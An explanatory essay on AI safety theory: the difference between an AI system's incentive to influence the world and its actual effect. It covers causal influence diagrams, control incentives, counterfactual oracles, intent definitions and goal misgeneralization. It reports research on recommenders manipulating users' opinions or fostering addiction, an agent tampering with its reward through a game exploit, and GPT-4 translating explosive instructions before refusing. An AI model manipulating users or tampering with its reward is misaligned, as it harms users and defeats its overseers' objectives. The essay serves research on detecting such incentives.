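# Having no incentive to influence the world versus having no effect on it

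## Two things people mean when they say an AI tool will not steer the world

AI safety researchers distinguish between a system's incentives and its effects. A system has an incentive to influence something when doing so would help it score better on the objective its designers gave it. It has an effect on something when its outputs change that thing, for whatever reason. The two often occur together. For example, a recommender that gets more clicks from angrier users will tend to make users angrier, if it learns well enough. But a system can also change things it has no incentive to change, and people can easily miss this when they argue that a predictor or a chatbot is safe because it isn't trying to do anything.

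*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 people, a sample that mirrored the US population on several demographic measures, read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the Third World Liberation Front student protests of 1968. One group read Wikipedia's accounts. Another read default summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher, with no request for any slant. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries that the researchers had prompted to lean liberal or conservative. The summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47, and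 readers of the default GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57.

That shift is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and not very robust. When the researchers split the readers by ideology, the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives, and a Bayesian analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group. The participants also answered right after reading, so we don't know whether the shift lasted. Even if it is real, it is hard to see what GPT-4o stood to gain from it. The readers' answers went to the researchers, not back to the model, and nothing in the instruction counted changing a reader's mind as success. Something in OpenAI's training may have favoured the liberal framing, though Shu and colleagues did not trace where it came from, but favouring a framing is different from benefiting when readers adopt it.

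Now imagine a company that offers such a summariser and assures its users that the thing will not steer their views. Write W for whatever is at stake, here the readers' opinions. The assurance could mean either of these:

- The system has no reason to change W. Moving W would not improve its score.
- The system makes no large difference to W. With the system in use, W ends up close to where it would have been otherwise.

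GPT-4o's summaries look compatible with the first claim. If one trusts the 0.1 points, they count against a strict version of the second.

The claim that a system has no incentive to influence the world is less reassuring than the claim that it has no effect, because it leaves open what happens to the readers, who are the ones who care. It isn't logically weaker, though, because a system might have every incentive to change W but be unable to, and so have no effect.

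People often rely on the first claim, that a system has no incentive to influence the world, when they talk about *tool AI*, a system that gives people predictions, answers or recommendations and does not pursue goals of its own. Many of the gravest worries about advanced AI assume that it has goals. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, cites the argument that advanced systems would have an incentive to accumulate resources and avoid shutdown, since both would help with a wide range of goals. A system without goals would lack that incentive, so it seems safe. People disagree about whether useful tools would stay free of goals, but even if they would, the argument supports only the first claim.

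Having no incentive to influence part of the world is sometimes enough to make an AI system safe. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar et al., 2022) explains when. It calls part of the world *delicate* when it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do damage by influencing it, and suggests a person's political beliefs as an example. The paper proposes removing the system's incentive to control the delicate part. The system may still influence that part, but the paper counts the system as safe if the part is also *stable*, which roughly means that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Safety therefore requires an extra premise about the people, markets or other things being influenced, not about the AI. Carey calls stability an open question for every example he discusses, including opinions.

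### The vocabulary, on one small diagram

A recommender on a social network, for example, picks posts for a user. Its *output*, or decision, D, is the choice of posts. Its *objective*, U, is the quantity its designers have it maximise, here clicks. Its *policy*, π, is the rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns what it observes into an output. A policy is *best*, or *optimal*, if it maximises the expected objective, $E_\pi[U]$. There can be several optimal policies.

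Formal results about incentives mostly describe optimal policies, which real recommenders are unlikely to have. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that incentives allow an imperfect prediction of behaviour, assuming the system is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goal. The prediction may fail for a less capable system, which may miss a manipulation that would help it reach its goal, or manipulate by accident.

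A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of what causes what. Each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and the drawing marks out the decision (by convention a rectangle) and the objective (a diamond). An arrow into the decision means that the system can observe something before it chooses. Carey uses a diagram of the recommender with three nodes, and in words it comes to three arrows:

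- posts shown → user opinions
- user opinions → clicks
- posts shown → clicks

The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on. The posts also affect clicks directly, because some headlines get a click from nearly anyone. The arrows represent functions, $W = f_W(D, \varepsilon_W)$ for opinions and $U = f_U(D, W, \varepsilon_U)$ for clicks, where each ε covers everything the diagram leaves out, such as the user's mood or the day's news. The decision $D$ has no function until a policy supplies one. Fuller versions of the diagram add a node for the opinions the user held before she saw any posts.

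A *directed path* is a route through the diagram that follows the arrows forwards. Two of them lead from posts to clicks, the direct one and the one that passes through opinions. The direction is important because, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in an introductory post, information can travel both ways along an arrow while influence travels only forwards. Wet ground is evidence of rain, but nobody brings on rain by hosing the lawn. In the three-arrow diagram, then, clicks tell an observer something about opinions and do nothing to change them. (Whether that is true of real users, who click on an article and then read it, is another matter.)

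The route through opinions gives the recommender a possible reason to change them, and the formal test for an incentive checks for such a route. Suppose instead that every user, whatever her views, clicks an alarming headline six times in ten and a calm one four times in ten. The arrow from opinions to clicks is then gone, and changing opinions does not get the recommender more clicks. Its best policy is still to show alarming headlines all day. If those headlines also make people more fearful, that change is a *side effect*, meaning an effect on a variable that is not a route to the objective. A side effect can be foreseeable, and the recommender would behave the same even if the designers had predicted this one perfectly.

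Side effects can also occur when the arrow is present. Carey points out that a recommender may shift a user's preferences without intending to if the user would have clicked on the persuasive videos even with her original preferences. In that case the clicks alone justify the choice of video, and the shift in preferences is a side effect.

The size of an effect depends on the *baseline*, the policy or state of affairs it is measured against. Let $W^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ be the user's opinions when the recommender follows its policy π, and $W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)$ the opinions the same user would have had in the same circumstances under a baseline policy π′. The effect is the distance between the two. Nobody can observe both for one person, since she either saw the posts or didn't. Experiments get round this by comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups.

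The measured direction of an AI tool's influence can depend on the baseline. In the history experiment, the default GPT-4o summaries moved readers 0.1 points in the liberal direction compared with Wikipedia. Their readers were also about 0.2 points more liberal than readers of summaries prompted to lean conservative (who averaged 3.36), but 0.1 points more conservative than readers of the liberal-leaning summaries (3.67). Shu and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so the effect of reading a summary rather than nothing is unknown.

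Recommenders raise the same difficulty. A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, points out that if every available post changes the user's opinion on something, then showing her posts will influence her opinions however the system chooses among them. A careful recommender might then have almost no effect compared with one that picks at random from the same posts, but a large effect compared with an evening offline. Both figures would be correct, and a company could truthfully quote the smaller. Anyone told that a tool has no large effect on the world should therefore ask what the baseline is before asking for the number, and should also ask what counts as large.

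### Why "control incentive" became "instrumental control incentive"

The literature has changed its terms, and the older ones can make the claim that a system has no incentive to influence the world sound like the claim that it has no effect on it. In 2019 Everitt and co-authors defined an "intervention incentive", which a system has on a variable if it could score better given the power to set that variable at will. Carey, Langlois and their co-authors considered this definition too broad, because a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's resignation, even with no way to bring it about. Their 2020 paper replaced the term with "control incentive", which covers only variables that the system's decision can influence and that in turn affect its objective.

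Armstrong and Gorman's post criticized that paper, particularly its recipe for removing a control incentive, which they argued can fail when the variable is correlated with others that still affect the objective. A reply posted in the comments on the paper's behalf agreed that a system may still influence a variable without a control incentive, as a side effect of pursuing its true objective. For this reason, the reply explained, the preferred term was now "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish the concept from control as a side effect.

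The version accepted by the AAAI conference adopted the new name, "instrumental control incentive". In that version, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) explains that "instrumental" means that control of the variable is a tool for achieving utility, and states that the concept excludes side effects. A sentence from a 2020 text such as "the recommender has no control incentive on user opinions" therefore claims only that the recommender has no incentive to influence those opinions, though in everyday English it sounds much more reassuring. Carey's thesis later introduced a separate term for the wider idea, which includes side effects.

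Someone judging whether a particular tool will steer W can first check its diagram for a path from the output through W to the objective, then see whether the result holds when the diagram is redrawn in other defensible ways. If there is a path, the designers may be able to remove it by changing the objective, and experiments can show whether the system's behaviour changes too. The second claim, that the tool has no effect on W, needs separate tests of whether the outputs can reach W, whether their side effects push W in the same direction as deliberate manipulation would, and how large the shifts have been with real predictors and assistants. If the shifts are too large, the designers can penalise the system for moving W, although the penalty gives it an incentive to influence W that it may not have had before. Together, these checks can show which of the two claims the tool's safety depends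 on.

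## Testing whether a system has an incentive to control a variable

Suppose a recommender shows a user posts about pandas, she grows fond of pandas, and her clicks go up. We can't tell from this alone whether her change of opinion caused the extra clicks or only coincided with them. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two cases with a calculation. They keep the posts that the best policy shows, but replace the user's opinions with the ones she would have held if she had seen different posts, holding everything else fixed. Then they recalculate the expected clicks. If the result changes, the posts affect clicks through her opinions, and the recommender has an instrumental control incentive (*control incentive* for short) on those opinions.

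### Cats and pandas

An online discussion of this recommender gives a numerical example of the calculation. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves the first time she doesn't click. The recommender chooses the whole sequence in advance to maximize the number of clicks. The user clicks on a cat post 50% of the time. She clicks on her first panda post only 40% of the time, but reading it changes her opinion of pandas, and she then clicks on every panda post she sees.

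- **Five cat posts.** She makes the first click with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.25, and so on. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031, or about 0.97 clicks.
- **Five panda posts.** With probability 0.4 she clicks on the first, and then she clicks on all the rest. The expected total is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 clicks.
- **Five panda posts, with her opinion held unchanged.** Every link now has a 40% chance, so the expected total is 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026 + 0.010, or about 0.66 clicks.

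The best policy is to show five panda posts. Opening with a cat post and then switching to pandas gets 1.3 clicks. The test for a control incentive therefore compares 2.0 clicks with 0.66, and the difference of 1.34 is what the recommender gains through its effect on her opinion.

The gap of 1.03 between 2.0 and 0.97, the results of the two policies a site could actually run, combines two effects. Panda posts get 0.31 fewer clicks than cat posts from someone who doesn't care about pandas, but they also make her care about pandas, which adds 1.34 clicks.

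In the notation of the three-arrow diagram, let d be some alternative output, such as the cat posts. Under that output her opinions would have been $W_d = f_W(d, \varepsilon_W)$, with the same $\varepsilon_W$ and so the same user in the same circumstances. Putting those opinions into the click function gives

$$U_{W_d} = f_U(D, W_d, \varepsilon_U).$$

In this formula, the actual output D affects clicks directly, while d affects them only through opinions. The formula is a *nested counterfactual* because one what-if question (what would she have thought?) is inside another (how would she have clicked if she had thought that?).

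A system has a control incentive on W if, for every optimal policy π\*, some alternative output d gives

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{W_d} \mid pa^D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D],$$

where $pa^D$ is whatever the system observes before it chooses. (A strict diagram of the panda example would need a separate click and a separate opinion for each link, so that no arrows form a loop. Carey extends the definition to sets of variables, which makes it possible to hold all her opinions fixed together.)

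Everitt and colleagues note that this is what the computer scientist Judea Pearl called a *natural indirect effect*, the part of a cause's effect that travels through a particular intermediate variable. A doctor might want to know how much of the benefit of an exercise programme comes from weight loss. The natural indirect effect is the benefit that participants would lose if they stayed in the programme but each had the weight she would have had without it. It is called "natural" because each person's weight is set to her own value rather than to one value for everyone.

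A worrying system can pass this test because the definition requires every optimal policy to depend on the variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender whose user likes either comedy or drama. She watches anything that matches her taste, and also anything addictive. The recommender can infer her taste from past interactions, so it has two optimal policies: show her what she likes, or show her addictive content. Suppose we add a variable for craving, which addictive content produces and which keeps her watching. Removing the craving would reduce her viewing under the addictive policy but make no difference under the helpful one. Since one optimal policy doesn't depend on the craving, the recommender has no control incentive on it. Yet nothing in the objective favours the helpful policy, and training could easily produce the addictive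 one. When the absence of a control incentive depends on a tie like this, it gives the user little assurance.

The definition also uses ≠ where one might expect <, so a system can have a control incentive on something that lowers its score. Suppose calm headlines earn 40 clicks and alarming ones earn 50. The alarming ones also tire the user out, and they would earn 60 if she stayed fresh. The best policy is to show alarming headlines. If she were as fresh as she would have been under calm headlines, the expected clicks would change from 50 to 60, so the recommender formally has a control incentive on her tiredness. That fits poorly with the explanation that controlling the variable is a tool for achieving utility, because here her tiredness is a side effect that reduces clicks.

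### Value of control

Decision theorists had long worked with a simpler idea, the *value of control*. A variable W has positive value of control if the system could score better by choosing for itself the rule that W follows. Formally,

$$\max_{\pi} E_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi, g} E_\pi[U_g],$$

where g is any new rule for W, using the same inputs as the old one. Nothing in this formula requires that the system could bring g about through its output D.

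*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) calls the value of control an "intervention incentive". Its example is a system that uses the step count from a user's fitness tracker to recommend how many calories she should eat. The system's objective is her fitness. Her physical activity has value of control because more of it would make her fitter. The tracker's firmware also has value of control, because a more accurate step count would lead to better recommendations. An estimate of her walking distance that the tracker computes from the step count alone has none, because the best recommender can ignore it. But the system has no control incentive on her activity or the firmware, because no arrow in the diagram leads from the calorie recommendation to either.

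In the social network example, the opinions a user held before she saw any posts also have value of control, because they affect her clicks, but no post can change those earlier opinions.

The *counterfactual oracle*, a design by Stuart Armstrong that Everitt and colleagues analyse in the 2019 paper, is also based on the difference between benefiting from control and having it. Suppose a question-answering system earns a reward when its answer is correct. If people trust it, and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may pull out and make the prediction come true. The state of the world then lies on a path from the answer to the reward, so the system has a control incentive on that state. Armstrong's remedy is to toss a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer, and the reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine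 later checks it against the truth and assigns the reward.

On tails, the state of the world still has value of control, since the system would benefit if events came to match its answer. But the unread answer cannot influence events. On heads, the answer can influence events, but the system gains nothing by it. The system therefore has no control incentive on the state of the world in either case. (The people who read the answer on heads will still act on it, and the company may still fail.)

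The value of control remains useful as a warning, because a diagram may be wrong about what the system can reach. The variables with value of control are the ones the system could exploit if the diagram is missing an arrow. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention in 2019 that the right sequence of moves in Super Mario can make the game run arbitrary code. An agent playing the game might in principle use this to tamper with its own reward, through a path its designers left out of the diagram.

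### Reading the answer off the diagram

Computing a nested counterfactual takes the functions $f_W$ and $f_U$, and designers seldom know them. They are more likely to know which arrows exist, since many of these follow from how they built the system and its objective. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues proved a criterion that needs only the arrows:

*A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on W if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision D to the objective U that passes through W.*

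In the recommender's diagram, the posts lead to the user's influenced opinions, which lead to clicks, so the diagram admits a control incentive on those opinions. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so a recommender could raise its click rate with posts that stir up strong emotions. The user's original opinions are not on any path from posts to clicks, because no arrow leads to them from the posts. Clicks are trivially on such a path because they are the objective.

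The proof has two halves. Start with a diagram that has no path D → W → U. Then one of two links must be missing:

1. No directed path leads from D to W. Changing the output cannot change W, so $W_d = W$ for every user and every alternative output d. Swapping in $W_d$ swaps in the same value.
2. No directed path leads from W to U. Changing W cannot change the score, so the swap makes no difference to U.

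In both cases $U_{W_d} = U$ for every user, so the averages are equal and there is no control incentive. This half of the proof does not assume that the policy is optimal, so it can also apply to real recommenders, which are not optimal. If the diagram is right and has no path through W, no policy gains or loses utility through its influence on W.

For the other half, suppose the path exists. Everitt and colleagues then construct a case where the incentive is real. The system chooses D to be 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is zero. The score then equals D, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which scores 1. If W is replaced by the value it would have had under D = 0, the zero passes down the rest of the path and the score drops to 0. Because the score changes, the system has a control incentive on W.

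A diagram "admits" an incentive if some choice of functions gives one, which is all this construction shows. There is no incentive without the path, whatever the functions are, but there may be an incentive if the path is present. No rule based only on the arrows can do better, because every diagram with a path is compatible with at least one system that has the incentive.

A path can easily exist without an incentive. For example, a diagram may include an arrow from opinions to clicks even if opinions make no difference to how anyone clicks. In the addictive recommender, there is also a path, but a tie between two best policies removes the incentive.

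The counterfactual oracle shows that a diagram can admit a control incentive that the system does not have. Suppose a single diagram covers both outcomes of the coin toss. It needs an arrow from the answer to the world, for heads, and an arrow from the world to the reward, for tails. Together these arrows form a path from the answer to the reward through the world, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the state of the world. But the two arrows never operate on the same toss. On heads the reward is zero whatever the world does, and on tails the world is the same whatever the answer was, so the nested counterfactual always equals the actual reward. A safety reviewer who saw only the combined diagram would raise an alarm about a design meant to remove this incentive.

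In practice, the criterion is useful mainly for ruling out an incentive. When it finds a path, the reviewer has to look at the numbers or run experiments to tell whether the incentive exists.

### Intent

People who worry that a recommender is trying to change someone's mind are usually worried about something closer to *intent* than to incentive. Ward and colleagues define intent by an agent's reasons for acting. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for it, provided that other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't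 intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ some alternative that it could have followed. The central condition is

$$E_\pi[U] \leq E_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

where $Y_\pi$ stands for a set of variables Y held at the values they take under π. In words, the alternative catches up with the actual policy once it gets the same Y for free. The set must also be as small as possible. Otherwise Bob's insurance money and Alice's car could go into the set together, and the car would count as something he intended.

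This builds on a 2018 definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which Ward and colleagues think is wrong about particular outcomes. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest possible reward, although nothing it showed her put her to sleep. Ward and colleagues read Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition as implying that the recommender intends her to watch *only* when she is asleep, because an agent can intend only the best possible outcome. Ward and colleagues avoid this by applying the guarantee only in circumstances where the agent's choice makes a difference. The recommender then intends her to watch when its choice of content got her to watch.

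Carey calls the existing definitions *additive*, because they start with the worse policy and add the influence on W that it lacks. He proposes a *subtractive* version, which starts with the best policy, removes its influence on W, and checks whether its score falls to that of the worse policy. The subtractive version is closer to a control incentive, which requires only that the score change at all.

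The example of cat and panda posts shows that these definitions can give different answers about the same recommender. The recommender has a control incentive on the user's opinion of pandas, because the panda posts' total is 2.0 if that opinion changes and 0.66 if it doesn't. Compared with showing five cat posts, it also has subtractive intent to change the opinion, because without the change the panda posts' total falls below the cat posts' 0.97. But it has no additive intent by the same comparison. A user who already loves pandas still clicks on cat posts half the time, so their total stays at 0.97, which is less than 2.0.

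The verdict in the additive case reverses if the list of alternatives includes one cat post followed by four panda posts. That sequence falls short of 2.0 largely because the user hasn't yet come to love pandas, and it would match the best policy if her first click and her opinion were both what they would have been under five panda posts. Anyone who claims that a system "does not intend" to influence its users should therefore specify what else the system could have done.

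Despite these differences, all of the definitions share one graphical criterion. A diagram admits intent to influence W if and only if it has a directed path D → W → U. Ward and colleagues proved this for their definition, and Carey proved it for both of his. If there is no such path, holding W at the value it takes under another policy doesn't change either policy's utility. If there is one, the agent intends to influence W in the example where every variable copies the one before it.

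The criterion applies to a different diagram, though, because a control incentive depends on how the world works, whereas intent depends on how the agent believes it works. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a case well known to philosophers. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car out of nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

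An AI system can have a control incentive without the matching intent, and vice versa. A recommender that hasn't learned the link between opinions and clicks may have a control incentive on opinions without intending to change them. If no such link exists but the recommender has wrongly learned one, it may intend to change opinions even though doing so gains it nothing. So when the designers' diagram has no path through W, they can rule out intent only if the system's own model of the world also lacks that path.

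We can't directly observe what a language model believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, based on whether the system acts differently when the outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that this agrees with their main definition if the system would act optimally however the outcome is fixed and departs from its default behaviour only to score strictly better.

The researchers tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a few prompts. When a user said that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help. In another trial, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It kept giving hints when the user said "apple" and stopped when the user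 said "banana".

In a less clear-cut trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the mention of C-4 may have led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Any sentence that fixes the outcome also gives the model new information, and the model may be reacting to that. The trials used a handful of prompts to a model now several generations old, and they illustrate the method without establishing how reliable the method is. Still, the method needs no diagram of the system's objective, so outsiders could try it on a commercial assistant.

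### Side effects and size

The test for a control incentive leaves out side effects, such as the loss of Alice's car. Carey's wider concept, the impact incentive, covers them.

The test also gives little idea of how strong an incentive is or how large its effect would be. The graphical criterion treats an arrow that accounts for a millionth of a click the same as one that accounts for a million clicks, and Everitt and colleagues list the inability to compare the strength of different incentives among the limits of their results. Knowing the functions helps only partly, because the gap of 1.34 in the panda example measures how many clicks the recommender gains from the change in the user's opinion, not how much her opinion changes. If panda posts beat every other sequence by only a hundredth of a click, an optimal recommender would still choose them, and the user would end up just as fond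 of pandas.

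## Modelling choices that change the result of the incentive test

The criterion for a control incentive depends only on the arrows in a diagram. Two competent people can draw the same system differently and get opposite answers. A reviewer who receives a diagram with no path through users' opinions therefore needs to know how else its author could have drawn the system.

### One Q-learner, two diagrams

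Carey gives an example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, about a *Q-learner*. This system keeps a score Q(s, d) for each action d in each situation s, as an estimate of the reward that will follow. It picks the action with the highest score and corrects the scores as rewards come in.

Suppose a video app uses a Q-learner to pick a video for a user, and the reward is the number of episodes she watches the next day. A cliffhanger leaves her hooked with probability 0.8, and a documentary does so with probability 0.1. She watches five episodes if she is hooked and one if she isn't. After enough training, the scores are:

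- **Cliffhanger:** 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2
- **Documentary:** 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

The Q-learner picks the cliffhanger.

The obvious diagram treats the whole Q-learner as the agent and the reward as its objective. The video affects the user's state the next day, which affects how many episodes she watches, so there is a path from the video to the reward through her state. If we keep the cliffhanger but give her the state she would have had after the documentary, the expected reward drops from 4.2 to 1.4, so the Q-learner has a control incentive on her state.

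Suppose we treat only the software that compares the scores as the agent. Its objective is the score, which depends only on the current situation and the video. The video still affects her state the next day, but no arrow leads from her state to the score, so the score stays at 4.2 whatever state we give her. In this diagram the system has no control incentive on her state, and getting her hooked is a side effect.

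The app is the same in both cases, and so is her 80% chance of getting hooked. Carey points out that a harmful influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective. In the video example, this tuning happened during training. The cliffhanger has a high score because hooked users watched more, so the software can favour whatever hooks people without detecting that anyone is hooked. A company could truthfully say that its recommender "only maximises a predicted score", but the user still wouldn't know whether it will favour videos that hook her.

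*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests a check for cases like this, which counts something as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different consequences. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If the ice sent it the wrong way three-quarters of the time, a mouse that had learned this would try to go left. But a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

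To apply this check to the Q-learner, suppose that cliffhangers hooked people no more than documentaries do, and that the company trained the system again. Both scores would be 1.4, and the preference for cliffhangers would disappear. The result is different for the recommender that shows alarming headlines to people who click on them regardless of their views. It would go on showing the headlines even if they stopped making people fearful, because the fear was a side effect.

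Kenton and colleagues also use this idea to say when the arrow criterion is reliable. Besides the variables, they draw the rule that each variable follows, and they add an arrow from one rule to another when changing the first would change the second. The arrow criterion is reliable only if no rule apart from the agent's own policy depends on another rule. The diagram with the score as the objective doesn't meet this condition, because the scoring rule came from data about how videos affect users.

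The incentive test can also give a misleading result for a design that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, which rewards a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts rather than for her actual clicks. Their diagram has no path through her influenced opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks, some of which may have happened because posts had changed people's opinions. Everitt and colleagues warned that the model must predict what the *original* user would click, but their diagram looks the same whether or not the engineers follow this advice. A reviewer should therefore ask what data each learned function in a diagram came from.

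The modeller still has to make some judgments. Kenton and colleagues would draw a similar system as two agents, one that follows the scores and one that tries to make them accurate, and the single-agent criterion doesn't apply to that diagram. Carey notes that adding the scoring function as a second decision-maker would not change which variables pass the criterion, but that the results still depend on which parts the modeller treats as rules and which as ordinary variables.

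### Arrows that only record correlations

A diagram can predict everything that will happen under every policy and still lead to the wrong conclusion about incentives. Everitt and colleagues show this with two diagrams that differ in whether an arrow leads from W to the objective.

For example, suppose that alarming posts always frighten a user and that frightened users always click. The accurate diagram has an arrow from fear to clicks. Another diagram might replace that arrow with one straight from posts to clicks, which removes the path through fear. Both diagrams predict fear and clicks after alarming posts and neither after calm ones, so they would fit any log of posts, fear and clicks equally well, whatever the recommender showed.

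Decision analysts, who developed influence diagrams to help people make choices, have often accepted both versions. Under one of their conventions, a diagram is acceptable as long as everything the decision influences lies downstream of it. This works for choosing posts, since both diagrams give the same expected clicks for each post, but not for testing for a control incentive, which depends on why a post gets clicks.

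Real users vary more than this, so their data contains some clues. If people who are more frightened after seeing the same posts tend to click more, fear may be causing the clicks, but a bad day could also cause both. An ordinary A/B test, in which a company shows different posts to randomly chosen groups, doesn't settle this either, because it randomises the posts and not the fear. The direct check is to change people's fear in some other way, such as with a reassuring message from outside the app, and see whether their clicks change.

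When no such experiment is possible, it is safer to include the doubtful arrow and risk a false alarm than to leave it out and risk missing a real incentive.

### Several decisions over time

The criterion covers a single decision, but most assistants and recommenders make many, and the incentive at one decision can depend on what the system does at the others. Carey's example is a combination lock with the code 9-9. An agent sets the first digit, then the second, and gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens. If the first digit is 9, the agent has a control incentive on the second, because only a 9 will open the lock. If the first digit is 8, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever it does next.

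The panda recommender works the same way if we treat each post as a separate decision. Making the user fond of pandas increases clicks only if some later posts are about pandas.

So "the system has no control incentive on W" could mean several things when there are several decisions. Carey distinguishes four versions of an incentive at a given decision, each of which implies the next:

1. It exists whatever policy the system follows.
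2. It exists under every optimal policy.
3. It exists under at least one optimal policy.
4. It exists under at least one policy, optimal or not.

The lock has the incentive under every optimal policy, since all of them start with a 9, but not under every policy.

For a safety claim, we would like to rule out the fourth version, since real systems aren't optimal. This is also the version we can rule out using the arrows in the diagram. Carey proves that we can pick one decision, treat all the others as ordinary variables, and apply the one-decision criterion. This works because once we fix the policy for the other decisions, each of them is a function of its inputs, like any other variable in the diagram. If there is no path through W, none of the four versions exists at that decision. We then repeat this for every decision.

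This procedure can fail if the diagram covers too short a period. For example, a tutoring app's objective might be the number of students who renew their subscriptions at the end of the month. A diagram of one answer and the student's rating of it may have no path through her confidence in working alone, but a diagram of the whole month probably has one, because a student who can't manage without the app is more likely to renew. The diagram therefore needs to cover the whole period over which rewards count toward the objective. That can be difficult when the relationships between variables change during that period, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge is hard to express in their diagrams.

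### The training objective and the goal the system learned

So far, the objective in the diagram has been the quantity that the designers trained the system to maximise, but a trained system might pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on.

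Another of their experiments bears more directly on the incentive test. An agent in a maze collected keys and used them to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing and the delay would have reduced its time-discounted reward. A diagram of the test maze with the reward as the objective would show that the extra keys did not help the agent score better, and we might conclude that it had no reason to collect them.

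This doesn't contradict the theorem behind the arrow criterion, which covers only the objective in the diagram and not other goals the system may have picked up in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines the problem for any learning system, not only those trained by reward, so a tool that learned only from examples could also have it.

The check is to test the system in situations where the training objective and its likely substitutes would lead to different behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. This requires guessing the substitutes. The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level or simply to move right, and the researchers needed further experiments to support the second explanation. They also found that the part of the system that chose actions and the part that estimated their value had learned different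 substitutes, so it may be wrong to look for one learned goal.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin.

### Reading goals from language models

It would be better to find out what a trained model is pursuing than to guess. Researchers have begun to try this with language models, but their methods can't yet be used to replace the designers' objective in the diagram with the model's own.

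Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully eight models used their abilities to achieve a goal that the researchers gave them. The models built towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. The researchers first tested each skill separately, such as estimating a block's height, and then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. The score is

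$$GD = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c} E[R_{\pi_c}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where R is the model's performance, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\pi_c$ ranges over the policies available to something with the model's skills. If random towers averaged 14 cm, the model's towers 16 cm and the simulated best 17 cm, the score would be 2/3.

Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. For models like these, a diagram that assumes an optimal policy is only a rough guide to behaviour. The method also needs a goal to measure against, so it wouldn't reveal a goal that nobody had thought of.

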